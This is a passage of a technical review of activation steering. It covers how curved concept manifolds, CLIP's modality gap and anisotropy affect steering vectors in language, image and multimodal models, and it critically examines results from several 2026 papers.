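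Large overlaps can explain a steering vector's side effects, but not why it works on one prompt and fails on another. Adding αs to an activation changes the reading of a probe b by α(b·s), whatever the activation was. The same vector can therefore have different effects only if the activations start at different distances from a threshold, later layers respond differently to the same change, or the concept's direction varies across activation space.

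## Concepts that lie along curves

Some concepts, such as weekday, age and hair curliness, have many values in a fixed order. A network may represent these values along a curve in activation space. The direction from one value to the next then changes along the curve, so a single steering vector can't match it everywhere.

### Weekdays on a circle

Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43).

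The distance from the centre to the midpoint of a straight line between two days is the cosine of half the angle between them.

| Days apart | Angle | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 103° | 0.62 |
| 3 | 154° | 0.22 |

The line from Monday to Thursday therefore passes at only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no natural activation lies. (Averaging latents in an image generator shortens them in the same way.)

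The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so linear probes still work. Along Tuesday's direction, Tuesday scores 1 and its neighbours, Monday and Wednesday, score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday. An equally good probe exists for each of the other six days.

No single direction represents "later in the week". The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is 1.76 from the centre and 18 degrees back from Thursday towards Wednesday. Rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees would move every day to the next one, but adding a fixed vector cannot.

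### Manifold steering

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether following such a curve gives more natural outputs than cutting across it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar ones about months, letters and ages.

They took the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32 and kept the 64 directions of greatest variance. Then they averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages in order. This curve is the concept's activation manifold, and it closes into a loop for weekdays and months.

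The behaviour manifold is a second curve, built from the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. The outputs are averaged for each answer, and taking square roots then puts every averaged list on a sphere of radius 1, where the curve is fitted. This curve is also a loop, because most of the probability the model doesn't give to the answer goes to neighbouring days.

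Distances along the two curves correlated closely. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the behaviour curve.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look, because both curves pass through the same values in the same order. Even if the letters' averages were all equally far from each other, with no alphabetical structure, a curve through them in alphabetical order would have about the same length between each letter and the next. Distances along it would therefore correlate almost perfectly with distances along any other evenly spaced curve.

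The stronger evidence comes from intervening on the model. For each pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points on the straight line between their average activations and 50 on the curve. They replaced the model's activation with each point in turn and averaged the output probabilities over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability shifted from one day to the next in order, whereas along the straight line it jumped from the first day to the last, and tokens unrelated to weekdays sometimes became more likely than any single day.

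They summarised this with an energy, which adds up the distances from the outputs to the behaviour curve. The distance between two distributions p and q is

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

which is zero when they are identical.

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the energy was 2.8 times lower on the curve. According to the paper's appendix, each figure is a sum over the 50 points. An even split between two distant days is about 0.35 away from any natural output, so three such points would account for the whole weekday total on the straight line. The outputs were therefore close to natural along most of that line, with a short jump in between. For ages, the average distance per point was much larger, at 0.27 on the straight line and 0.10 on the curve.

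A jump alone doesn't show that a concept is curved. If the log-odds of Thursday over Monday rise steadily from −10 to 10 along a path, Thursday's probability goes from 1% to 99% within the middle 46% of the path. The skipping of Tuesday and Wednesday is more informative, but a flat circle doesn't explain it. Suppose the later layers scored each day by the activation's component along that day's direction in the plane. Along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation's direction passes through Tuesday's and Wednesday's, so each would have the highest score for part of the way.

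The days probably also differ along directions outside the plane. If each day has its own component, perpendicular to the plane and to the other days' components, the midpoint includes half of Monday's and half of Thursday's but none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's. Once these components are longer than about 0.55 times the circle's radius, Monday and Thursday score higher there than the days between them. The jump may therefore be due as much to these components as to the circle.

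The same approach works for surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid, with an arbitrary word standing for each position. After about 2,000 words, the activations for the positions formed a curved sheet. Steering along the sheet changed the row without changing the column, or the reverse, while steering in a straight line again produced jumps. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the activations for weekday questions with larger additions formed separate circles, and the model was less certain of the day along these circles.

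### Comparing the paths in the same subspace

The two paths also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The straight line replaced all 4,096 numbers, while the curve replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. The difference in energy therefore can't be attributed to the shape of the path alone.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran both paths within the same 64 components and on the same four tasks, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. They also tried a learned geometry, training an encoder so that distances between its codes matched distances between the model's outputs, and then looking for the shortest path under those distances. The energies they report are on a different scale from the ones above.

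| Task | Straight line | Curve | Learned geometry | Straight line and curve end on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 29% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 42% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 100% |

The curve's advantage almost disappears. The weekday result means little, because both paths barely moved the model and left the target day at only 5% probability. For months and ages, both paths always made the target the most likely answer, but the straight line had slightly lower energy. The curve still produced an orderly progression for ages, with 95% of the values between start and target becoming the top answer at some point.

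The learned geometry did much better on weekdays and months but worse on letters and ages. It also replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, and when Oozeer and colleagues confined such encoders to the 64 components, the encoders had little effect on the model. How much of the activation a method replaces may therefore matter more here than the path it follows. Testing a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions in the same set-up would help settle this.

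### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, a method they call pullback. They chose a path along the behaviour curve, such as from Thursday's natural output to Sunday's, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line between the two days' average activations and could change 32 components.

The paths it found bent towards the activation curve. The table shows how closely they followed it, where 1 is a perfect match.

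| Task | Path found from outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the correlations between distances. Many different activations can produce the same eight probabilities, so the search could have ended up far from natural activations. However, the score counts only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so a path could leave the curve in some other direction and still score well.

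They repeated both tests on a small world model, a network that predicts the next video frame of a car that must climb out of a valley. Its activations for different car positions lie on a curve that nearly closes, because the activations for the far wall are close to those for the goal. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

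The correlation between distances was 0.99 along the two curves and 0.06 for straight lines, but this agreement is partly built into the method. Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "behaviour" from the activation's distances to points on the activation curve. Matching this behaviour therefore forces an activation towards the curve, so the pullback test could hardly fail. The video frames don't have this problem, because the network's decoder produces them.

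All these experiments interpolate between known class averages, whereas ordinary additive steering can start from any prompt's activation and often has no known destination. Manifold steering needs a start, a destination and the order of the values between them. As Oozeer and colleagues point out, the fitted curve doesn't define a path from an activation that isn't on it. If the aim is only to make the model answer "Thursday", one can use Thursday's average directly, so the path doesn't matter.

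### Beliefs about a distribution of numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case where a steering vector reaches its target but also changes something else. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the curve. They call this the model's belief about the curve's mean and standard deviation.

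With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues subtracted the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for a mean of 700, and added half the difference to the activations for 300. The output's mean moved to about 500, but its spread became much too wide. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

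They attribute the wider spread to the curvature, but perfect bell curves wouldn't need a curved path. The log-probability of a number n is −(n − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 gives

$$-\frac{(n-300)^2+(n-700)^2}{4\sigma^2} = -\frac{(n-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

which is a bell curve with mean 500 and the *same* spread. The steering took place at the last layer, where scores are a linear function of the activation apart from a final rescaling. Adding half the difference should therefore have worked almost perfectly if the model's beliefs were exact bell curves. The rescaling can't easily explain the failure, because it lengthens a shortened midpoint, which would make the output narrower.

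The tails are the likely cause. Under an exact bell curve with mean 300, the log-probability of 700 is 8 below the peak. If the model's log-probabilities never fall more than 4 below the peak, the average of the two beliefs gives 300, 500 and 700 the same probability, so the distribution is far wider. In that case, the curve would reflect how the model approximates a bell curve, and the concept of a mean wouldn't itself require a curve.

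Wide distributions also occur without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the input from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions shifted quickly to the new mean, but their spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. So an activation away from the curve for a spread of 100 may be one the model also produces without steering, when its predictions are uncertain.

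Probes for the mean were accurate even though the activations lay on a curve. A classifier for nine means reached 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means, which Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature. That inference is convincing only if the probe gets a new threshold for each pair, since a threshold of 325 can't separate 400 from 450 on a straight line either.

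### Ordered concepts in image generators

Image generators offer a clearer test because one can prompt them for the intermediate values. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Butt, Skierś and colleagues did this with FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. For each concept, they wrote prompts for five ordered levels, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five images from the same random noise. They contrast these concepts with weekdays, for which Engels and colleagues found few natural states between neighbouring days. If there are few such states, the arc between two days is hardly more natural than the straight line.

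The middle levels were well away from the line between the first and last levels, typically scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means perpendicular to it. Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30% of the change lies along the line. But if the scale compares lengths, the limit is about 71% by the Pythagorean theorem, since 0.7² + 0.71² is about 1.

A better test of whether the levels form a smooth curve is to fit a curve to some of them and check whether it predicts the levels left out of the fit. Distance from the line doesn't show a smooth curve, because the averages for any five different prompts won't line up exactly.

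Their method, KANSteer, uses an encoder to turn an activation x into a single number z, its position along the concept. A decoder γ turns any position into a point in activation space, with each coordinate a smooth function of z. (The name refers to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn such one-variable functions.) Steering then adds the difference between two points on the curve:

$$x' = x + \gamma(z+\alpha) - \gamma(z)$$

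If γ is a straight line with direction w, this becomes x + αw, which is ordinary additive steering. Unlike manifold steering, KANSteer can start from any image, because it keeps everything in x that the curve doesn't describe.

The table gives results for the one-step version of the model, averaged over concepts. The first measure compares the change in the image with the change in the text, and the second compares the steered images with images from direct prompts.

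| Measure | Linear | KANSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended change (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Distance from prompted images (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Share of activation change unexplained | 62% | 47% |
| Same share, fitted on the first three levels only | 69% | 55% |

The curve outperforms the line on every measure, including on levels it was not fitted to, so the bend is unlikely to be an artifact of the five prompts. With linear steering, hair often stayed straight and then suddenly became curly, while KANSteer produced wavy hair in between. But the curve leaves nearly half of the activation change unexplained, so a single position along a curve also describes these concepts only roughly.

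Curvature may not explain the whole gain. Human age lies close to a line, and linear steering reaches the target age. Yet Butt and colleagues call age the clearest improvement in FLUX.1-dev, a slower version of the model. At the middle age, KANSteer cut the unwanted change to the image by about 70%.

The linear baseline may also have been a poor fit. For hair curliness, the most strongly curved concept, a straight line captures 75% of the variation in KANSteer's curve. But the linear model's predicted changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the actual changes, compared with 0.88 for KANSteer's. A straight line fitted to KANSteer's curve would probably have come much closer to the actual changes.

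### Curveball steering and the distortion ratio

These studies chose concepts with an obvious order. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations for ordinary steering targets, such as power-seeking, are curved as well. Its main evidence is a distortion ratio, which is the geodesic distance between two points divided by the straight-line distance. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on a surface, so the ratio is 1 if the surface is flat and larger if it is curved. The paper therefore takes values far from 1 as evidence against linearity.

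They train variational autoencoders to find the surface. An encoder compresses each activation into a short code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an activation. The appendix shows that they measure the two distances in different spaces. The geodesic length is the length of the decoded path in activation space, while the straight-line distance is ‖z₁ − z₂‖, the distance between the two codes.

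A linear decoder can therefore give any ratio. Suppose it multiplies codes by 10 and places them on a flat sheet in activation space. Two codes at distance 1 become activations at distance 10, so every ratio is 10 even though the sheet is flat. If the decoder instead stretches one code direction by 2 and another by 20, the ratios range from 2 to 20, so a spread of ratios isn't evidence of curvature either. Training pushes the codes towards a standard size, so the ratio depends heavily on how large the activations are.

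A better test of curvature would compare the geodesic's length with the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations, because that ratio is exactly 1 for a flat sheet. The published ratios don't refute linearity, and their differences between concepts may only reflect how widely each concept's activations spread.

The steering method doesn't depend on this ratio. It uses kernel PCA to describe each activation with about 20 coordinates, which are polynomial functions of the activation's original values. It adds the difference of means in those coordinates, maps the result back to activation space, and restores whatever the coordinates left out. The mapping back is nonlinear, so a fixed step in the new coordinates becomes a different step for each activation.

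Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data lying on spheres of different sizes. On the most strongly curved spheres, it strayed about a third as far from the data as linear steering did. But the test favours Curveball. Those spheres have a radius of 0.5, while steering strengths go up to 20, so linear steering must overshoot. In this experiment, Curveball maps its result back by taking a weighted average of data points, which can't land far outside the data however strong the steering is.

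The table shows results for two small language models. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of choosing the target answer, in percentage points, and the last four give the increase in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Target | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
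| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball did better than plain addition in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight open-ended ones. In Llama, plain addition was about twice as effective for humour and three times as effective for rudeness.

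Curvature is only one possible reason for the cases where Curveball performs better. Its steps vary in size and direction between activations, and Hsu and colleagues found that varying the strength alone can make even random directions steer well. A fairer baseline would be additive steering whose strength also adapts to each activation.

### How far a straight step can go

Defenders of concept directions can reply that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so adding a vector should work if the step is small enough. This is true, and we can work out how small the step must be. Near any point, a curve resembles a circle of some radius R. A step of length h along the tangent ends at a distance from the circle of

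$$\sqrt{R^2+h^2}-R \approx \frac{h^2}{2R}$$

Halving the length of a step along the tangent cuts the error to a quarter. A straight line of length c between two points on the curve is off by at most about c²/(8R), where R is the curve's radius of curvature, so it can be twice as long as a tangent step for the same error.

The acceptable error depends on the later layers, but the natural scatter of activations around the curve is a reasonable guide. If activations scatter by ε around a curve of radius R, a step along the tangent can be about √(2Rε) long before its error exceeds the scatter. With a scatter of 0.1R, the limit is about 0.45R for a tangent step and 0.89R for a straight line between two points on the curve. On the weekday circle, neighbouring days are 0.87R apart, so a straight line between them just stays within this scatter. A line from Monday to Wednesday misses the circle by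 up to 0.38R.

The direction must also be tangent to the curve at the point where the step begins. After a distance h along the curve, the tangent has turned by h/R radians, so at 0.45R it has turned by 26 degrees. Taking many small steps and recomputing the direction after each one would follow the curve, much as dual steering does in the geometry of the softmax. The reply therefore supports adding small vectors whose direction fits the current activation, but not the claim that one direction represents the whole concept.

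Butt and colleagues describe linearity as a local approximation. For images, the curves they fitted were almost straight over short stretches of a concept. The share of variation that a straight line misses grew with the length of the stretch, reaching 14% for facial expression and 25% for hair curliness over the full range.

For some concepts, a single direction works over a useful range. Wurgaft and colleagues cite *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* as evidence that steering raises a concept's log-probability linearly with α when the concept is a direction. Linear steering also reached the target for human age in FLUX.1 and raised rudeness in Llama by 86 points on a 100-point scale.

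Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that curvature causes the familiar failures of linear steering, such as incoherent text and off-target effects. Their experiments cover only concepts whose values appear directly in the output, and they leave refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to future work. For concepts like refusal and sycophancy, it isn't clear what the intermediate values would be.

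## Concept directions in image and image-text models

Models that handle both images and text are useful for testing whether anisotropy interferes with steering, because their activations form two separate clusters, one for each kind of input, both far from the origin.

### CLIP and the modality gap

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Both produce vectors, called embeddings, with the same number of dimensions. During training, CLIP learns to produce embeddings with a high cosine similarity for an image and its caption, and a low one for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, we can compare its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choose the closest.

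In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of this space, even when the images and captions are about the same things. They define the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For 5,000 images and their captions, with every embedding rescaled to length 1, the gap had length 0.82.

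The average cosine was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts. If c is the average cosine between an image and a randomly chosen caption, the squared length of the gap is 0.47 + 0.51 − 2c, so c is about 0.15. On average, two unrelated images are therefore much closer in angle than an image and an unrelated caption.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. Encoders with random weights already put their outputs into narrow cones, and different random weights give different cones. Training then keeps the cones apart. When they reduced the gap to 0.04 before training, it grew back to 0.75. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, found that the gap appears even without the other proposed causes, and attributed it to the training method.

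The gap's effect on performance is mixed. When Liang and colleagues moved the two clouds, CLIP classified everyday objects slightly better with a larger gap (90.8% instead of 90.1%) and satellite photographs better with a smaller one (56.5% instead of 54.1%). Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, explain such differences with simple algebra. If x is an image embedding, t_k the caption embedding for class k and Δ the gap, then

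$$(x-\Delta)\cdot t_k = x\cdot t_k - \Delta\cdot t_k$$

The last term is the same for every image, so subtracting the gap only raises or lowers whole classes' scores. This can help or hurt, depending on which classes scored too high before. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as encoders get larger, but accuracy does not improve steadily.

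### Two ellipsoidal shells

CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1 before comparing them, which puts them all on a sphere whatever their original arrangement was. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, therefore measured the embeddings before this step. They used a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional embeddings and the validation set of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions.

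After the average image embedding was subtracted from each image embedding, the remaining vectors had an average length of 7.59 with a variance of 0.19, so the standard deviation of their lengths was about 6% of the average. The image embeddings therefore lie in a fairly thin shell centred on their mean rather than on zero. For a Gaussian latent with 512 equal variances, the spread in length would be about 3%. If the embeddings are roughly Gaussian, a spread of 6% corresponds to an effective dimension of about 150.

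The distance from zero to the centre of the image shell is 0.94 times the distance from that centre to a typical image. For text, the ratio is 1.03. With these ratios, the earlier formula for a shared mean gives average cosines of 0.47 for images and 0.51 for text, matching the values Liang and colleagues measured. A displaced mean is therefore enough to explain the narrow cones.

The shells are ellipsoids rather than spheres because a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, and they are tilted because the coordinates are correlated. Most of the displacement from zero comes from a small number of coordinates, and a straight line in two of them separates all the images from all the captions. High dimension can't explain this separation, because a linear probe in two dimensions can fit only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings of thousands of points.

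In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in means accounts for most of the gap between image and text embeddings and most of their linear separability. It doesn't account for the whole mismatch between the two distributions, so matching the means doesn't make them coincide.

### Clusters on a sphere

A mean and a covariance describe where a shell is and how it is stretched, but not whether points are spread evenly over it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, argue that they form clusters for different kinds of content. They treat images and text separately. For each, they whiten the embeddings, rescale them to length 1 and fit a mixture of K clusters,

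$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, C(\kappa_k)\, e^{\kappa_k\, \mu_k\cdot u}$$

where u is a rescaled embedding, π_k is the share of embeddings in cluster k, μ_k is the direction of its centre and κ_k controls how tightly it is packed. C(κ_k) makes each cluster's probabilities add up to 1. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for points on a sphere.

A single Gaussian fitted to whitened embeddings gave captions about rare things much lower probabilities than captions about common ones. It separated the two groups with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the mixture, where 0.5 means no separation. The mixture was also better at recognising photographs from outside MS-COCO. With the threshold set to accept 95% of MS-COCO images, it wrongly accepted 48% of the outside images, compared with 68% for the Gaussian.

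Part of this advantage may come from overfitting. Yu and colleagues used the MS-COCO validation images both to fit and to test the densities. With about 5,000 images, a mixture of 500 clusters has only ten images per cluster on average, so it can fit individual images far more closely than one Gaussian can.

There is also no clear sign of a natural number of clusters. Yu and colleagues scored how well the words for an image's clusters matched its caption, and got 0.670 with 70 clusters, 0.673 with 500 and 0.671 with 1,000. The clusters may be a convenient way to divide a space that varies continuously.

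The two accounts are compatible. Yu and colleagues whiten the raw embeddings first because they are off-centre and stretched, as Levi and Gilboa found. Whitening turns each ellipsoidal shell into a roughly spherical one centred on zero, and the mixture then describes how density varies across that shell. Both accounts also require a separate description of each modality.

### What these shapes imply for concept vectors

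As in language models, subtracting the mean representation of images without a concept from the mean of images with it cancels the shell's displacement from zero. The shell's stretching remains, so probes and steering vectors can still differ.

A difference between modalities, by contrast, contains the whole modality gap. Suppose we have photographs of dogs but only captions for everything else, and we subtract the average caption embedding from the average dog photograph embedding. If the dog part of the resulting vector has length 0.3 and is perpendicular to the gap, which has length 0.82, the vector's cosine is 0.34 with the dog part and 0.94 with the gap. Adding the vector to a caption's embedding would mostly make that embedding look like an image's.

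Clusters are a problem for a single concept direction only if the concept shifts embeddings differently in different clusters. If making something wet shifts the embeddings of dogs and streets in the same direction, one vector works for both, however far apart the clusters are. If the two shifts are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. For k such shifts, the similarity is 1/√k, or 0.32 for ten clusters. The mixture model describes where the clusters are, so we can't use it to determine which case applies.

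Yu and colleagues steered with the centre of a cluster associated with cats. They strengthened or removed an embedding's component along it, kept the embedding's length fixed, and turned the result back into an image. Strengthening the component made the cat more prominent, and removing it suppressed the cat. This is encouraging for concept directions within a clustered space, but it is a single illustrated example.

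Images and text may also need separate vectors for the same concept, even without the gap. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and another on its text embeddings, then matched features that were active for the same image–caption pairs. The two features for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58, and those for policemen 0.50. These values are far above chance in 512 dimensions, but the directions are still 55 and 60 degrees apart. The autoencoders may account for some of that angle, since two autoencoders can learn different directions even from the same embeddings.

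Lee, Kwon and colleagues then steered image embeddings towards 80 kinds of object and retrieved the closest real photographs. They used captions to identify the feature for each object, but steered by adding the direction of its partner feature in the image autoencoder. This method retrieved photographs of the object more often than steering with features from a single autoencoder trained on both images and text.

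### Changing the colours that a model reports

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested concept vectors in models that answer questions about images. In these models, an image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of activations, which a language model processes along with the question. The researchers steered the encoder's output in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters.

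They made vectors for six colours from synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, in three ways:

- The centroid vector is the average activation for a colour minus the average over all colours and shapes.
- The probe vector comes from a linear classifier trained to detect the colour.
- The PCA-probe vector is the probe vector projected onto the few directions along which the probe vectors for different concepts vary most.

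To change colour A into colour B, they replaced each image token's activation h with

$$h' = h + (h\cdot v_A)(v_B - v_A)$$

where v_A and v_B are the two colour vectors, rescaled to length 1. This is additive steering along v_B − v_A, except that the strength differs from token to token. It removes whatever component h has along v_A and puts an equal amount along v_B.

They applied this to 60 real photographs, ten for each of six colours, and changed each photograph to each of the other five colours, for 300 operations in total. The table shows how often the model reported the new colour.

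| Model | Centroid | PCA-probe | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 95.7% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| InternVL | 88.4% | 92.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen | 84.7% | 32.2% | 3.7% |

A model that only lost the information about the original colour and picked at random among the other five would be right 20% of the time. The centroid vectors did far better in all three models, although they came from flat synthetic shapes with a single shade per colour.

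Savietto and colleagues suggest that the probes learned shortcuts, directions that separate the training pictures but that the model doesn't use. This fits with unequal variance turning a probe, but not a centroid vector, away from a concept's average effect. Projecting the probe vectors onto their main shared directions removes some of the irrelevant part, which would explain why the projection helped in every model.

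Two other factors could explain the result, though. The probes were trained on pictures with several shapes, while the centroids were computed from pictures with one, so the data differed as well as the method. The step size also depends on the vector. Among vectors of length 1, the one along the difference of means has the largest average difference in h·v between activations with and without the colour. A probe vector therefore tends to capture less of the colour and add less of it back. Comparing the vectors at equal step length would show how much of the failure is due to direction.

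Subtracting the overall average removes the shared mean from v_A, but the strength h·v_A still includes the mean's component along v_A, even for tokens that show only background. This doesn't happen in ordinary additive steering. The success rates suggest that the mean's component does little harm here.

A harder test used synthetic pictures of several objects, and vectors for 36 combinations such as "red square". Steering succeeded if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and did not change its report of a third. Centroid vectors succeeded in 78% of cases in Qwen and 75% in Gemma, but only 36% in InternVL, where PCA-probe vectors reached 47%. Plain probe vectors almost never worked. The centroid is therefore the safest of the three choices, though not the best for every model.

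Besides the six colour vectors, Savietto and colleagues computed vectors for 100 hues and found that these lie along a closed curve, like the other curved visual concepts. The six vectors are therefore not evidence for a single colour direction. Changing red to blue worked because each colour had its own vector.

### Steering vectors that work on both images and text

Some recent models use one transformer to generate both text and image tokens. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, asked whether a vector computed from one modality can steer the other. They studied UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion).

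The experiments covered eight concepts, such as happy or sad, clean or dirty, and left or right. Each had 100 pairs of sentences that differed in a single attribute, like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of images edited to differ only in that attribute. The steering vector was the difference of means over the pairs, rescaled to length 1 at each layer. It was added at several neighbouring layers while the model generated text or images from 20 neutral prompts per concept.

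A judge model compared each steered output with the unsteered one and decided which showed more of one end of a concept, such as happiness. The question named one of the two ends at random, so the judge couldn't score well just by spotting signs of steering. Zeng and colleagues averaged the judge's success over a range of steering strengths. They defined recovery as the average for a vector from the other modality divided by the average for a vector from the same modality.

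| Model | Text vector on images, middle layers | Image vector on text, middle layers | Image vector on text, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 84% | 74% | 96% |
| Emu3.5 | 123% | 59% | 87% |
| Liquid | 129% | 39% | 91% |

The vectors clearly transfer, but recovery values above 100% arise mainly because vectors made from images steer images poorly in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Each kind of vector was also tested over its own range of strengths, which ended just after the output broke down. On images, that range was 1.5 to 3.3 times as wide for text vectors as for image vectors. Recovery therefore measures how much a vector can achieve before it ruins the output, not its effect at equal strength.

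Recovery varied by concept. Averaged over models and layers, it was 95% for emotion, both from text to images and from images to text. For size, it was 112% from text to images but only 32% from images to text. Vectors for left and right hardly transferred between modalities, and even vectors from the same modality rarely steered these concepts.

Some vectors for concepts that belong to only one modality also had sensible effects on the other. In UniAR, a vector derived from formal and colloquial sentences made people in images wear suits or casual clothes. A vector derived from sharp and pixelated images made text shorter and vaguer, and the text described "blurry" views. Random vectors of the same size didn't shorten the text in this way.

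### Cosines of 0.75 between random activations

These vectors transferred even though the activations are strongly anisotropic. The table gives the average cosine similarity between random pairs of middle-layer activations. To compute the centred values, Zeng and colleagues rescaled the activations to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean.

| Pair | UniAR, raw | UniAR, centred | Emu3.5, raw | Emu3.5, centred | Liquid, raw | Liquid, centred |
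|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Two images | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Image and text | 0.65 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.16 | 0.42 | −0.08 |

The centred values follow almost entirely from the raw ones. In UniAR, the squared distance between the two means is 0.75 + 0.74 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.19. Centring puts each mean at half the distance between them from zero, so its squared length is 0.19/4, or about 0.05. The part that varies between text tokens has an average squared length of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The predicted cosine between two centred text activations is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 0.16. The same calculation reproduces all nine centred values to within about 0.01.

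The raw cosine of 0.75 thus comes from a vector that all text activations share, and the 0.17 that remains is the modality gap. Neither appears in a steering vector computed within one modality, because both cancel in the subtraction. A large shared mean is therefore no obstacle to this kind of steering. UniAR has the highest raw cosines of the three models, yet its image vectors transferred best to text. (Its image tokens come from an encoder trained to match language, which may well be why.)

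It would still swamp a vector built from happy sentences alone. The experiment also says little about unequal variance, which centring leaves in place.

Zeng and colleagues also checked that the vectors don't transfer only because happy images and happy sentences have similar activations. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. The ratio was at least 7 for every concept. Some of this difference is due to the design, since the happy and sad images are edits of the same pictures. But the result still shows that two vectors can point in similar directions from very different starting points.

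### Similar vectors and successful transfer

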